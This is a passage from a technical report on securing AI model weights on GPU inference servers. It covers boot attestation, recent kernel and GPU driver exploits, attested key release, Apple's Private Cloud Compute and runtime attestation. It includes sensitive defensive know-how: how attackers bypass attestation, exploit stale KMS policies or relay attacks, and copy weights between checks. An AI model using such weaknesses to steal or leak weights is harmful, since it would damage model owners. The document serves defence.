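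Splitting a model across two servers improves security only if each server can decrypt no more than its own half. Each server's GPUs hold only half the model, but if both servers keep the complete file on an unlocked disk, root on either one can read the whole model from there.

### The kernel, the devices and the management controller

By default, root can access files and the memory of running programs. In practice, it can also get the weights held on the GPUs, because it can take control of the inference server and make it copy them back to main memory.

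The kernel has at least as much access as root, and NVIDIA's Linux driver runs partly inside the kernel, so a serious flaw in the driver can expose main memory as well as the GPU. In September 2026, NVIDIA published 98 vulnerabilities in its GPU display driver and rated 63 of them high, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). An earlier batch had 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. These totals include flaws in the Windows driver, and many of the flaws may not help anyone steal weights, but some directly threaten confidentiality. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a Linux driver flaw that could let an advanced attacker leak sensitive memory. The usual fix for such flaws is a new driver, and an ordinary boot quote will not show whether the node has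 installed it.

The *IOMMU* is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device with DMA can read. With strict settings, a network card can reach only the buffers the kernel has opened for it. Some operators turn the IOMMU off or let devices bypass it, because its checks can slow transfers. Malicious firmware on a network card could then copy the page cache without running any program on the main processor.

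The management controller's access is less direct. In the threat model of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an attacker can use the controller to interact with a GPU's configuration, and can also replace the GPU's firmware. Both are ways to gain control of the GPU rather than simply read its memory. Someone with the controller's password and the node's root password can also log in through the controller's remote console, as if sitting at the machine. Restarting the node from another disk is also possible, but would change the boot measurements.

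Physical access matters more for main memory than for GPU memory. The main memory of most servers is on removable modules. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor chip, and according to the paper, probing it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

### Flaws that gave control of GPU hosts after a normal boot

All the access described so far exists by design or through the operator's settings. Three recent attacks show how someone with much less access could reach the weights without changing the boot measurements.

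Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel that became public in April 2026. It lets an attacker who can run programs on the node as an ordinary user become root, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). The attack alters files only in the page cache. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) says that it leaves no trace on disk and may also let an attacker escape from a container, a packaged program with its own files that shares the host's kernel and page cache. Attackers were using the flaw by early May.

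An attack would not have changed the boot measurements, because it left the kernel and the other boot files on disk unaltered. A verifier can reject nodes with an outdated kernel, but only once a fixed one exists. The person who reported the flaw published a working exploit on 29 April, and Red Hat released its first fix on 4 May. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned in its advisory that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel. Ubuntu's *USN-8289-2* (2026), which announces the fix for one of its kernels for NVIDIA systems, is dated 25 May. An operator could have run the newest approved kernel and received clean attestations from every node while any local user could become root on them.

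In the meantime, Red Hat published a workaround: kernel command-line settings that block the affected function. On a node that boots with GRUB, these settings are recorded in PCR 8, so a verifier could have required them. This is probably the most useful boot attestation can be against runtime attacks, but it depends on someone knowing about the flaw and updating the policy quickly.

**NVIDIAScape** is a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to a node's GPUs. To exploit it, an attacker has to get the node to run a container image they have prepared. Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, reports in *NVIDIAScape* that such a container could gain root on the host and then steal the models of every other customer on the same hardware. NVIDIA announced the flaw in July 2025 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Operators who could not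 update immediately could switch off the faulty feature.

A company that runs only its own containers faces less risk from this flaw than a cloud provider that runs its customers' containers. It is still not safe, because an attacker could tamper with an image in the company's repository, and Wiz notes that the node doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. Boot attestation is less useful here than against Copy Fail. The toolkit is ordinary software on the main disk, so on a typical node neither the attack nor the update changes the boot measurements.

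**GPUBreach**, an attack from April 2026, is a form of Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. The attacker must first be able to run an ordinary program on the GPU that holds the data. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that the program can then read and write any of the GPU's memory, and can also gain root on the host through bugs in NVIDIA's driver. The IOMMU doesn't prevent this. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the researchers could read secret keys from GPU memory and reduce a language model's accuracy from 80% to zero.

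The obvious defence is error-correcting memory, which repairs flipped bits, but in August 2026 another attack, GPUThor, defeated it and reached root on the host (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). Fixing the driver bugs that GPUBreach uses would block its path to the host, but a program that can already read all of the GPU's memory can steal the weights without reaching the host. The safest course is to keep untrusted programs off any GPU that holds the weights.

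Both demonstrations used the RTX A6000, a workstation card with a different type of memory from the H100's, so they are weak evidence about the GPUs in large AI clusters. But they show that the separation between programs on a GPU can fail while all the software is in its approved state. Flipping bits in a running GPU's memory changes no boot file, so the PCR values would stay the same.

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud disclosed that an intruder had broken into South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which it runs, through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a container and that malicious code later turned up on some of the hypervisors, the programs that run customers' virtual servers. Without confidential computing, a hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual server it runs. 每日经济新闻's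 *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026) reports that some customers' servers had communicated with outside addresses and that the company was warning those affected of a possible leak. NHN Cloud had not named the driver version or the flaw. Whether the hypervisors would still have passed a boot attestation depends on whether the malicious code had changed a measured file and whether the machines had restarted since.

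## Releasing the decryption key only to an attested node

A node needs the plaintext weights in GPU memory while it serves a model, but the operator can choose which nodes can decrypt them. The operator keeps the weights encrypted in storage and gives the key only to a node whose attestation shows it booted approved software. Engineers call this *key release*, and it makes a clean attestation a condition for loading the model. Without it, a failed attestation is only a warning that somebody has to notice and act on.

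The check can take place in the node's own TPM or remotely in a key management system (KMS), the service that holds keys and controls who may use them.

### Sealing the key in the node's TPM

*Sealing* ties a small secret to particular PCR values. While setting up the node, the operator gives the TPM the decryption key and the PCR values required for its release. The TPM returns the key in an encrypted package that only that TPM can open, and the node stores the package on its disk. At each boot, the start-up software passes the package back to the TPM, which returns the plaintext key if its current PCR values match the required ones. In the toy example of a three-stage boot, the TPM would release a key sealed to the value 90 after the approved boot, but not after the altered bootloader had left the register at 93.

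Sealing needs no outside service, so a node can restart during a network outage. But the operator has to decide in advance which boot state unlocks the key, and can't easily withdraw that decision. A thief who takes only the disk can't decrypt it, but one who takes the whole server can switch it on and let it unlock its own disk, unless start-up also requires a password. Kernel updates change the PCR values, so the operator has to either seal the key again after each update or use a policy that accepts any values the operator has signed.

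The boot PCRs normally keep their values after start-up, so an intruder with root could also get the key from the TPM hours later. To prevent this, the start-up software can extend one of the required PCRs with an extra value as soon as it has the key. The PCR then no longer matches the value required to release the key, and nothing can restore it until the node resets.

Sealing also fails if the measurements are wrong. *CVE-2024-13745* (2026), an entry in Amazon Web Services' list of security flaws, describes a bug that lets an attacker make the TPM record one disk partition layout while the firmware and operating system use another. The layout goes into PCR 5, which disk encryption systems commonly rely on.

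### Asking a KMS for the key

Published designs for AI servers mostly use a KMS. One of the clearest accounts is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by an AI developer and a security company now called Irregular. The model in that design runs inside a TEE, but an ordinary node can use the same exchange. The node first copies the encrypted weights from storage. Then:

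1. The node opens an encrypted connection to the KMS.
2. It generates a temporary key pair and sends the KMS a signed attestation document that contains its measurements and the public key.
3. The KMS verifies the document and compares the measurements with its policy.
4. If they match, the KMS encrypts the weights' key to the temporary public key and sends it back.

The node decrypts the reply with its temporary private key and can then decrypt the weights. The temporary key pair protects the reply from anyone in between, including other programs on the same machine that relay the traffic.

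Releasing a key only to an attested node is already a commercial service for servers that have just boot attestation. AWS (2025) announced it in September 2025 for its virtual servers, including those with GPUs. The customer writes reference measurements into the key's policy. AWS's example policy requires particular values of PCR 4 and PCR 12, and requires the server to have a particular role in the customer's account.

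A policy can cover more than the boot software. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for clusters of confidential virtual machines that sets three conditions for releasing a secret. The machine's launch measurement must be on an approved list and its firmware must be recent enough. The container image must match a signed list. The secret's own policy must allow its release to that combination of machine and container. The last condition lets two companies keep models on the same hardware while ensuring that neither one's software can get the other's key.

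### Envelope encryption

The KMS does not normally encrypt the weights itself, because they are too large to send through it. Operators use *envelope encryption* instead, with two keys:

- stored weights = Encrypt(data encryption key, weights)
- wrapped key = Encrypt(key encryption key, data encryption key)

The wrapped data encryption key is a few dozen bytes long and can be stored next to the weights, while the key encryption key stays in the KMS. To load the model, the node sends the wrapped key with its attestation document, and the KMS returns the unwrapped key. An operator can replace the key encryption key by rewrapping the data encryption key, without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights.

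Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a KMS changes the condition for decrypting the weights from knowing a key to having permission under a policy. This is true of the key encryption key, but the data encryption key ends up in the node's memory, where the KMS cannot control it.

### What key release prevents

With either design, someone who steals a disk or a backup gets only ciphertext. A node with an altered bootloader or kernel produces the wrong measurements and gets no key. A machine the operator has never approved also gets no key, if the check covers its identity as well as its software.

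*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that rents computing power from anonymous owners, who have full physical control of their servers. Each owner receives a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. An agent in the machine's initial file system sends an attestation to a key broker, which releases the disk key only if the measurements match values recorded in advance. Otherwise, the start-up halts and the disk stays encrypted. The broker also requires every later request to come from the same IP address, to stop an owner from copying the disk and starting it elsewhere. An IP address is weaker proof of identity than a key inside a TPM, because an owner can put a second machine behind the same address.

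These protections are worth having because a large company has many more disks, backups and spare machines than nodes serving a particular model, and key release makes most of them useless to a thief who lacks the key. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can store the ciphertext for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

### A day on an attested node

Suppose that a node with ordinary boot attestation passes every check in the morning, and an attacker breaks into it in the afternoon.

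| Time | Event | Evidence available to the KMS or verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The node boots approved software | Measurements match |
| 09:02 | The KMS releases the data encryption key | One release to an approved node |
| 09:05 | The node finishes loading the weights | None |
| 14:00 | An attacker takes over the kernel | None |
| 14:05 | The verifier requests a new boot quote | Quote is clean |
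| 15:00 | After a network alarm, the operator revokes the key | The KMS refuses all later requests |

From 14:00 the attacker can copy the plaintext weights. At 10 gigabits per second, the attacker would have copied a one-terabyte model by about 14:13, well before the revocation.

If the data encryption key is still in memory, copying it is even easier. A typical key is 32 bytes, so it fits in a single network packet and no limit on outgoing data would stop it from leaving. The attacker also needs the encrypted weights, but these may be easier to steal than the plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the operator can keep the weights in storage with a lower security level than the TEE because they are encrypted, but this is reasonable only while the key is secret.

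If the node has already erased the key, the attacker may be able to request it again. The boot measurements at 14:05 are the same as at 09:02, so a KMS that checks only those measurements will accept the request. The attacker controls the node's software and can generate the temporary key pair, so the KMS encrypts the reply to a key the attacker holds.

Revocation at 15:00 stops the KMS from unwrapping the key for anyone, so if the node restarts at 16:00, it can't load the model. But the running node no longer needs the KMS. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that disabling a KMS key affects the data keys beneath it only when something next needs to unwrap them. In its example, a server keeps reading and writing an encrypted disk after the customer disables the key. The failure comes only when someone detaches the disk and tries to reattach it.

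The operator therefore also has to shut the node down, which ends the attacker's access but does not affect copies already made. Ordering the node to erase its weights cannot replace a shutdown, because the attacker's kernel can ignore the order. Re-encrypting the stored weights under a new key and deleting the old files helps only if the attacker has copied the old data encryption key but not yet the encrypted weights.

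In practice, there may be no attestation after start-up. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the attestation handshake for its confidential computing as "typically a one-time startup event", so that it does not slow down users' requests. In the twelve steps of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key arrives at step 10 and the service starts accepting traffic at step 12. Every check in that flow therefore happens before an outsider can send the model server a malicious request.

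### Erasing the key and limiting its lifetime

A node needs the data encryption key only while it loads the weights, so the simplest improvement is to erase the key at 09:05. An attacker who arrives at 14:00 then has no key to copy. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which the TEE erases a different key, the one that decrypts users' requests, when the task is complete.

Erasing the key achieves little if the attacker can request another copy from the KMS. Extending a PCR after start-up works here too, because later attestation documents will no longer match the release policy. Alternatively, the KMS could check the reset count in the TPM's quote and refuse a second release to a node that has not restarted. Either measure would make the 14:05 request fail, but the plaintext weights would still be in GPU memory.

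A key *lease* gives the node the key for a limited time and requires a new attestation for each renewal. In a related approach, the service in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) receives the key to a model owner's private adapter (a small set of weights that modifies a larger model) and works within sessions of limited length.

A lease's effect depends on what enforces its expiry. If the node's own software has to delete the key and clear the weights, the lease works only on nodes where that software still works as designed. Asad and colleagues put the time limit on certificates, which other machines can enforce. Their programs need these certificates to communicate with the rest of the cluster, and the certificates last for hours rather than days. If the operator has removed a software version from the approved list, renewal fails, and other machines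 refuse the connection once the old certificate expires. This can cut off an outdated or compromised node without its cooperation, but the node keeps the data it already has.

How much renewal helps also depends on what the new attestation measures. If the lease is hourly and the attestation covers only boot measurements, the compromised node would still get its renewal after 14:00. Patidar and colleagues have each machine attest again about every 72 minutes, and the platform takes a machine offline if it fails. An offline machine gets no new work, but it keeps any disk key it already has.

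### Keys that stay in protected hardware

Hardware can use a key on the node's behalf without giving it to the operating system. AWS does this for encrypted disks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, Nitro hardware holds the plaintext data key and uses it to encrypt and decrypt the disk traffic. An attacker with root on the server can't copy the key, so revoking it and detaching the disk ends access to the ciphertext. Until then, the hardware decrypts every block the server reads, so the attacker can read the model file.

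*Tessera* (2026) proposes also keeping the plaintext away from the host. In its design for small devices, a secure part of the chip loads the key directly into a decryption engine between the main memory and the AI processor. The weights stay encrypted in main memory, and the engine decrypts them as they stream to the processor. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the on-chip memory that receives the plaintext. This would defeat the attacker at 14:00 more thoroughly than any lease. However, the design is for devices whose processors share one memory, and large data-centre GPUs have their own memory.

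### An offline KMS and a record of every release

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a node has to load the weights. In the timeline, it could be online from 09:01 to 09:05. The attacker's request at 14:05 would then get no answer, regardless of the node's measurements, and neither would a request made with stolen KMS credentials while the KMS was offline.

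How practical it is to keep the KMS offline depends on how often nodes restart. If 1,000 nodes each restart once a week at scattered times, there are about 143 restarts a day. At five minutes each, with no overlap, the KMS would be online for almost 12 hours a day. Restarting the nodes in batches of 50 would reduce this to 100 minutes a week, but a node that crashed between batches would have to wait for the next one. An offline KMS therefore suits a few nodes with a highly restricted model much better than a large public service.

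Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging each use of the KMS to decrypt the weights. A good log would show a second release to a node that has not restarted, or any release to a person's account. The log must be stored where an attacker on the node can't edit it. But an attacker can read GPU memory without sending a request to the KMS, so the day's log could contain only one legitimate entry, from 09:02, even though the weights had been stolen.

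### People who can change the policy

An attacker can also get the key without taking over a node. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who compromises a company's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, identifies the KMS key that protects them, and edits the key's policy to allow decryption from the attacker's own account. No attestation takes place, and every node remains in its approved state.

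Anyone with permission to edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights, even if the current policy admits only attested nodes. The cloud provider is in a similar position if it runs the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two alternatives. The model's owner can run a KMS on its own machine, so that an attacker can't get the key through the cloud account. The owner then has to build a secure KMS that checks attestations correctly. Alternatively, the KMS can run inside the TEE with the model, so that the key never leaves the TEE. This is difficult on some current systems because they have no permanent storage inside the TEE.

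Another approach is to divide the authority to release the key. In *EigenAI*, the decryption key exists only as shares held by several parties, and a set number must cooperate to reconstruct it. Each party releases its share only to an attested TEE. If three of five shares were needed, an attacker who changed one party's release policy would get one share, which is too few to reconstruct the key. In the default mode of Asad and colleagues' system, the cluster's key broker checks the attestation, then a customer-run service checks it again and encrypts the secret to the attested program's public key. An attacker who controls the broker therefore gets only ciphertext.

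A policy can also be too weak from the start. AWS provides a tool that calculates the reference measurements for a server image. OSV's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025), a security advisory from December, reports that the tool omitted PCR 12 by default. On these servers, PCR 12 records changes to the kernel command line. With Secure Boot off, someone with enough rights in the customer's account could add a command-line setting that disabled the integrity check on the main file system. PCR 4 kept its expected value, so a policy that checked only PCR 4 would still have released the key. AWS added PCR 12 to the tool's output in version 1.1.0, but customers have to add it to older policies themselves.

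### Old images that are still approved

Suppose a company moved all its nodes to a patched kernel after Copy Fail but left the old kernel's measurements in the KMS policy. An attacker who could restart a node with the old image would still get a clean attestation and the key. Anyone with ordinary user access to that node could then become root and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the equivalent attack on TEEs "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and say its effects could be devastating.

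The operator can fix this by removing old measurements from the policy when their software is retired, and immediately if it is retired because of a security flaw. During an update, however, nodes with the old image and nodes with the new one both need the key. If the operator removes the old measurements too early, any node that has not yet been updated will be unable to reload the model after a crash. The operator could shorten the overlap by updating quickly, or stop releasing keys to the old image and accept some lost capacity. If attackers are already using the flaw, losing capacity is usually less harmful than continuing to release the key to vulnerable nodes.

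### Sending the key to the wrong machine

An attestation shows that some machine has the approved software, but the KMS also has to know that the same machine will receive the key. In a cuckoo attack, which *PRA-TLS* (2026) calls a relay attack, the attacker answers the KMS with an attestation from a healthy machine. If the KMS checked only the measurements and the nonce, it would then send the key to the attacker.

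The temporary public key in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's exchange prevents the simple version of this attack. The healthy machine puts its own public key into the signed document, so the attacker receives a reply that only the healthy machine can decrypt. This protection depends on that machine's software choosing the key, but on the node in the timeline, the attacker chooses it from 14:00 onwards.

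Designs that build attestation into the connection itself have proved harder to secure. They use TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and many exchange the attestation evidence during the handshake that sets up the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft submitted to the IETF, analysed seven ways of tying the evidence to a connection during the handshake and proved all seven insecure in a formal model. One practical result is a flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system that tied its evidence to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so an attacker who extracted the key could redirect the session (CERT.hr, *CVE-2026-33697*). Sardar and colleagues advise developers to attest after the handshake instead.

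*TEE Anchor* (2026) treats this risk as smaller. It argues that tying the evidence to the server's certificate is enough unless the matching private key leaks, which under its assumptions requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues say that attacks work without physical access, and mention that bad random numbers could also make keys predictable. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely the private key is to leak. On an ordinary node, an attacker with root can read such keys from memory but can usually read the weights too. The relay matters more if the key leaks in some other way, because it could then give the weights to an attacker who has never controlled an approved node.

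## Locked-down software and repeated attestation as repairs to the argument

Key release gives a node access to the weights based on the software it booted, and the node may then keep them for weeks. The boot attestation is much better evidence of the node's state during those weeks if nobody can get into the node or change its software after start-up.

Suppose a company builds an image (the complete set of software that a node starts from) that provides no way to log in or load further programs, and contains nothing that can send the weights anywhere except to the GPUs. The image's hash covers these restrictions along with the programs, so a verifier that recognises the hash has evidence about how the node behaves after start-up as well as during it.

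In this form, the argument from a clean boot gets real support for two of its six premises: that nothing relevant has changed since boot, and that unaltered software doesn't give the weights away. In return it needs three additional premises:

- The boot measurements include the restrictions. If a settings file on an unmeasured disk can switch them off, the hash is the same with or without them.
- The node enforces the restrictions from before its first outside input until its next restart.
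- The enforcing code has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

Careful engineering can establish that the restrictions are both measured and in force. Thomas and colleagues do this by tying the attestation key to the restrictions. Their start-up script records the SELinux policy in PCR 11, and also a second policy that sets which files must match a known hash. The TPM signs with the attestation key only if PCR 11 and four other boot registers hold the expected values, so a machine that starts without the restrictions can't produce an acceptable report. The researchers altered each measured item in turn, and the system withheld the key every time.

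Ordinary Linux includes several features for building a locked-down image. Kernel lockdown stops even root from loading unsigned kernel code and, in its stricter mode, from reading the kernel's memory. A verified file system checks every block it reads from disk against a tree of hashes, so a boot measurement of the top hash covers every program on that disk. File-integrity measurement hashes chosen files when programs open or run them, and can block any file whose hash is wrong.

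### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The most complete published example is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 to run its larger AI models for users of its phones, tablets and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes nodes built on Apple's own chips, with an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS.

Administrators of an ordinary AI service can usually open a remote shell on a server to fix an outage, and Apple points out that it is hard to limit what they do there. A PCC node has no remote shell, interactive debugger or general logging system. Only metrics and log entries that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the node.

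Code can run on a node only if it is on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node runs. This also rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code while running. The attestation therefore covers all the code on the node. On an ordinary server, boot measurements usually do not cover the inference software.

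Apple also lets outsiders inspect the software. It records the measurements of all PCC code in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, and it promises to publish each production image within 90 days. A user's device encrypts its request only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a similar service for widely available hardware, treats Apple's design as the state of the art. It describes Google's equivalent service as hard to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor the binaries.

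The approach doesn't depend on Apple's chips. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, which are closer to what most AI companies use. These servers run the model in a TEE, but Apple also applies the ban on privileged access to everything from the firmware and host operating system up to the application. It also keeps attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input. At the time of the announcement, Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

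### From user data to weights

Apple designed PCC to protect users' requests, including from its own staff. For model files, Apple describes only integrity protection, which stops anyone from altering them unnoticed but doesn't keep them secret.

Much of the design would protect weights anyway. A remote shell, a debugger or careless logging could leak either kind of data, so removing them protects both. The public log could also strengthen key release. If a KMS gave the weights' key only to images in the log, an insider could not secretly approve an image with an export function. The insider could still approve one openly and might steal the weights before anyone examined the image.

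PCC's rules on deleting data don't protect model weights, which have to stay in memory for as long as the node serves the model. A node deletes each request once it has answered it, and loses the encryption key for its data disk at every restart, so an intruder finds little user data besides the requests in progress. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of the design, describes a similar limit for training, where computation that leaves no trace is probably impossible because a system that trains on data retains it.

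Apple's defence against physical attack doesn't carry over to model weights either. Apple accepts that a sophisticated attacker with access to a node might extract data while the node is processing it. It limits the damage by ensuring that one node can decrypt only a small portion of requests, and that nobody can steer a chosen user's requests to that node. But every node that serves a model may hold all of its weights, so a thief can attack whichever node is easiest to reach.

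### Attacks that need no new code

Apple plans for flaws in its own restrictions. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invites outside researchers to look for these flaws, with rewards of up to $1 million for running their own code on a node. Apple also used Swift, a language that prevents most memory errors, to write the software that receives and distributes requests, and it regularly replaces the memory spaces that handle user data.

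Even if a server runs only signed code, an attacker can misuse that code. In a *code-reuse attack*, the attacker overwrites addresses in a program's memory so that the program executes fragments of its own approved code in a harmful order. In a *data-only attack*, the attacker alters the program's data while the program follows a normal path. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), part of a draft framework for continuous attestation, gives the example of changing the variable that marks a user as an administrator.

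The inference server is an attractive target because it already has permission to read the weights and send data over the network. An attacker who hijacks it may not need a shell or a new program.

Flaws in the kernel can defeat the restrictions more directly. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from April 2026, let an attacker alter files in the page cache. A verified file system checks data on its way from the disk to the cache, so it would not have detected the change. However, the attacker must already be able to run code on the node, which on a locked-down image means hijacking a program first. The attack then requires two flaws instead of one. This is a substantial improvement, though an attacker with a large budget may well have both.

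### How far formal verification can support the last premise

Formal verification produces a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers. It is the most direct support available for the premise that the enforcing code has no exploitable flaw. Historically, it has been too slow for most software. The proofs for seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions of lines.

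A designer can instead verify the few parts that matter most. Thomas and colleagues build their attestation software with a toolkit that comes with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The proofs cover how the software carries out an attestation protocol, but not the Linux kernel underneath, which the researchers assume an attacker can corrupt.

An inference server handles many requests at once and depends on a kernel, a network stack and a GPU driver. Proofs about some of its libraries rule out some attacks, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw in any part the proofs don't cover. Locking down the image helps here too, because the company doesn't have to verify the components it removes.

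The proof's value also depends on which property it establishes. A program with no memory errors can still send the weights to anyone who asks, if its developers wrote it to do so. Ideally, the proof would show that the node's output reveals no more about the weights than the model's normal answers do, whatever requests arrive. This property is hard to state precisely because the answers themselves depend on the weights.

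Verification and attestation complement each other. A proof applies to one exact version of a program, and boot measurements can show that a node started that version. The company also needs assurance that the compiler correctly turned the verified source code into the measured binary.

### Asking for the boot registers again

Re-attestation means asking a running node for fresh evidence at intervals, in case its software has flaws after all. Its value depends on what the node measures each time. A second quote of the boot registers can show that the node has restarted with different software, or that it runs software the operator no longer approves, but not that an attacker has changed its memory.

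The rental platform that Patidar and colleagues describe, called Targon, re-attests every virtual machine about every 72 minutes, or 20 times a day. Each round goes as follows:

1. A validator, one of several independent checkers, sends the machine a fresh nonce.
2. The machine obtains a signed report that its GPUs are genuine NVIDIA hardware in confidential mode, with memory encryption on.
3. It places that report and details such as the GPU specifications inside a quote from the Intel processor, which also contains the measurements of the firmware, kernel and initial file system.
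4. The validator forwards the quote to the platform's key broker, which has Intel's attestation service verify it and then compares the boot measurements with the expected values.

If a machine fails, the platform moves its existing jobs elsewhere. The validators' results also determine how much each hardware owner earns.

The GPU report describes the GPU's current state, but the software measurements were taken at boot. No step in the cycle examines the running kernel or the programs on top of it. This suits the attacker the designers have in mind, a dishonest hardware owner who tampers from outside the virtual machine. The cycle could catch an owner who turns off the GPU's protection, but the machine could still pass all 20 daily checks after an outsider breaks in through a flaw in the inference server.

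### Measuring the running system

Thomas and colleagues take new measurements at runtime. They designed their system for a computer that filters email between a restricted network and an open one, and tested it on an ordinary four-core machine. For each attestation, a tool called LKIM examines the running kernel's code and the tables of addresses that direct its work. Other tools then check the access policy, the configuration files and the application's programs, and the TPM signs the results with its key.

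The order of these checks matters. If the tools checked the configuration first and the kernel last, an attacker who controlled the kernel could swap in a bad configuration after the first check, then repair the kernel before the last. Measuring the kernel first leaves the attacker much less time to do this.

A full attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, including 5.05 seconds for the kernel. Running one every 15 seconds reduced the number of emails processed by 1.3%. The slowdown could differ on an AI server, but based on these figures, checking the kernel several times a minute seems practical.

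The design assumes a strong attacker, who may log in as root, replace files, restart the machine in any state, and corrupt the running kernel and repair it again. It excludes three kinds of attack:

- tampering with the hardware or the start-up firmware;
- corrupting the kernel within the few seconds of an attestation, timed to the schedule;
- using a rootkit (malware inside the kernel) written specifically to deceive these tools.

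The researchers searched systematically for sequences of corruption, repair and measurement that would escape detection. They found none under these exclusions, but dropping any of them lets the attacker go undetected. The search also assumed that a measuring tool always recognises a corrupted target unless an attacker has compromised the tool or something it depends on.

For valuable weights, the exclusion of rootkits built to fool LKIM is the hardest to accept. LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is checking, so a rootkit can feed it false data. The researchers consider such an attack difficult, and for most intruders it probably is, but an intelligence agency that knew which tool a company used would have good reason to write such a rootkit. The researchers also outline a fix they have not built, in which LKIM runs in a protected area of a virtual machine where it can read the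 kernel's memory but the kernel can't alter LKIM.

One of their design rules is to avoid depending on secrets in memory. A system can follow this rule for a signing key by keeping the key inside a TPM, but it can't do the same for plaintext weights.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of runtime checks. It is the main document of a draft framework that the US research organisation MITRE published with two companies. By default, a node collects evidence every 60 seconds about its kernel, newly started programs and outgoing connections. The draft acknowledges that these checks can miss attacks. An attacker can use Linux's own tracing features to redirect kernel functions without changing the tables that the basic checks examine. Data hidden in a permitted connection also looks normal,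 and an inference server has permitted connections open to users all day.

Measuring more of a system doesn't always provide more evidence about theft. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds hashes of datasets, models and outputs to the attestation quote of a machine with an NVIDIA H100, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. A verifier can use the quote to prove which model produced an answer, but not to tell whether anyone else has read that model.

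### Control-flow attestation on the processor and GPU

Checking a program's hash can't reveal a code-reuse attack, because the attack doesn't change the program's code. *Control-flow attestation* instead checks the path the program takes through its code as it runs. The verifier works out in advance which jumps between blocks of code are legitimate. The node then records the jumps that the program makes, and the verifier looks for any that aren't legitimate.

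*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to programs that run partly on a GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to record separately. But it executes them in groups of up to 32 that follow the same path, so WarpGuard makes one record per group. It also records which GPU program the main processor started, from which point in its own code and with what settings. Without this second record, an attacker could substitute one approved GPU program for another without causing an illegitimate jump.

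To test WarpGuard, the researchers reproduced an attack that overwrites a return address in GPU memory to run a function that should never run, and WarpGuard detected the jump. But recording every block of code made inference on eight AI models 15.5 to 120 times slower, and recording only the start of each function made it 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Even if it recorded only function starts, a company that serves a model from 1,000 GPUs would need 1,900 to 6,900 to handle the same traffic.

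That estimate may be too high for a large language model. The tests used small models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a board for robots and similar devices, and the overhead fell when GPU programs ran for longer. One scientific benchmark with long-running GPU programs was only 1.3 times slower with function-level recording. Most of the overhead came from the general-purpose software that inserts the recording code. Some processors can record jumps in hardware with less than 5% overhead, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no public equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs.

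WarpGuard's assumptions limit its use against weight theft more than its speed does. It trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, so it doesn't cover attackers who control the kernel. It also doesn't cover most data-only attacks. The prototype collects the main processor's records but doesn't verify them, and it keeps the GPU's records in memory that a hijacked GPU program could overwrite before the main processor reads them.

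### Theft between two checks

Suppose a runtime check always detects an attacker who is present, and the operator blocks the node's network traffic as soon as a check fails. An attacker copying a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second needs a little over 13 minutes to finish.

| Time between checks | Most that can leave before the next check | Chance that a copy started at a random moment finishes in time |
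|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | The whole model | 81% |
| 15 minutes | The whole model | 11% |
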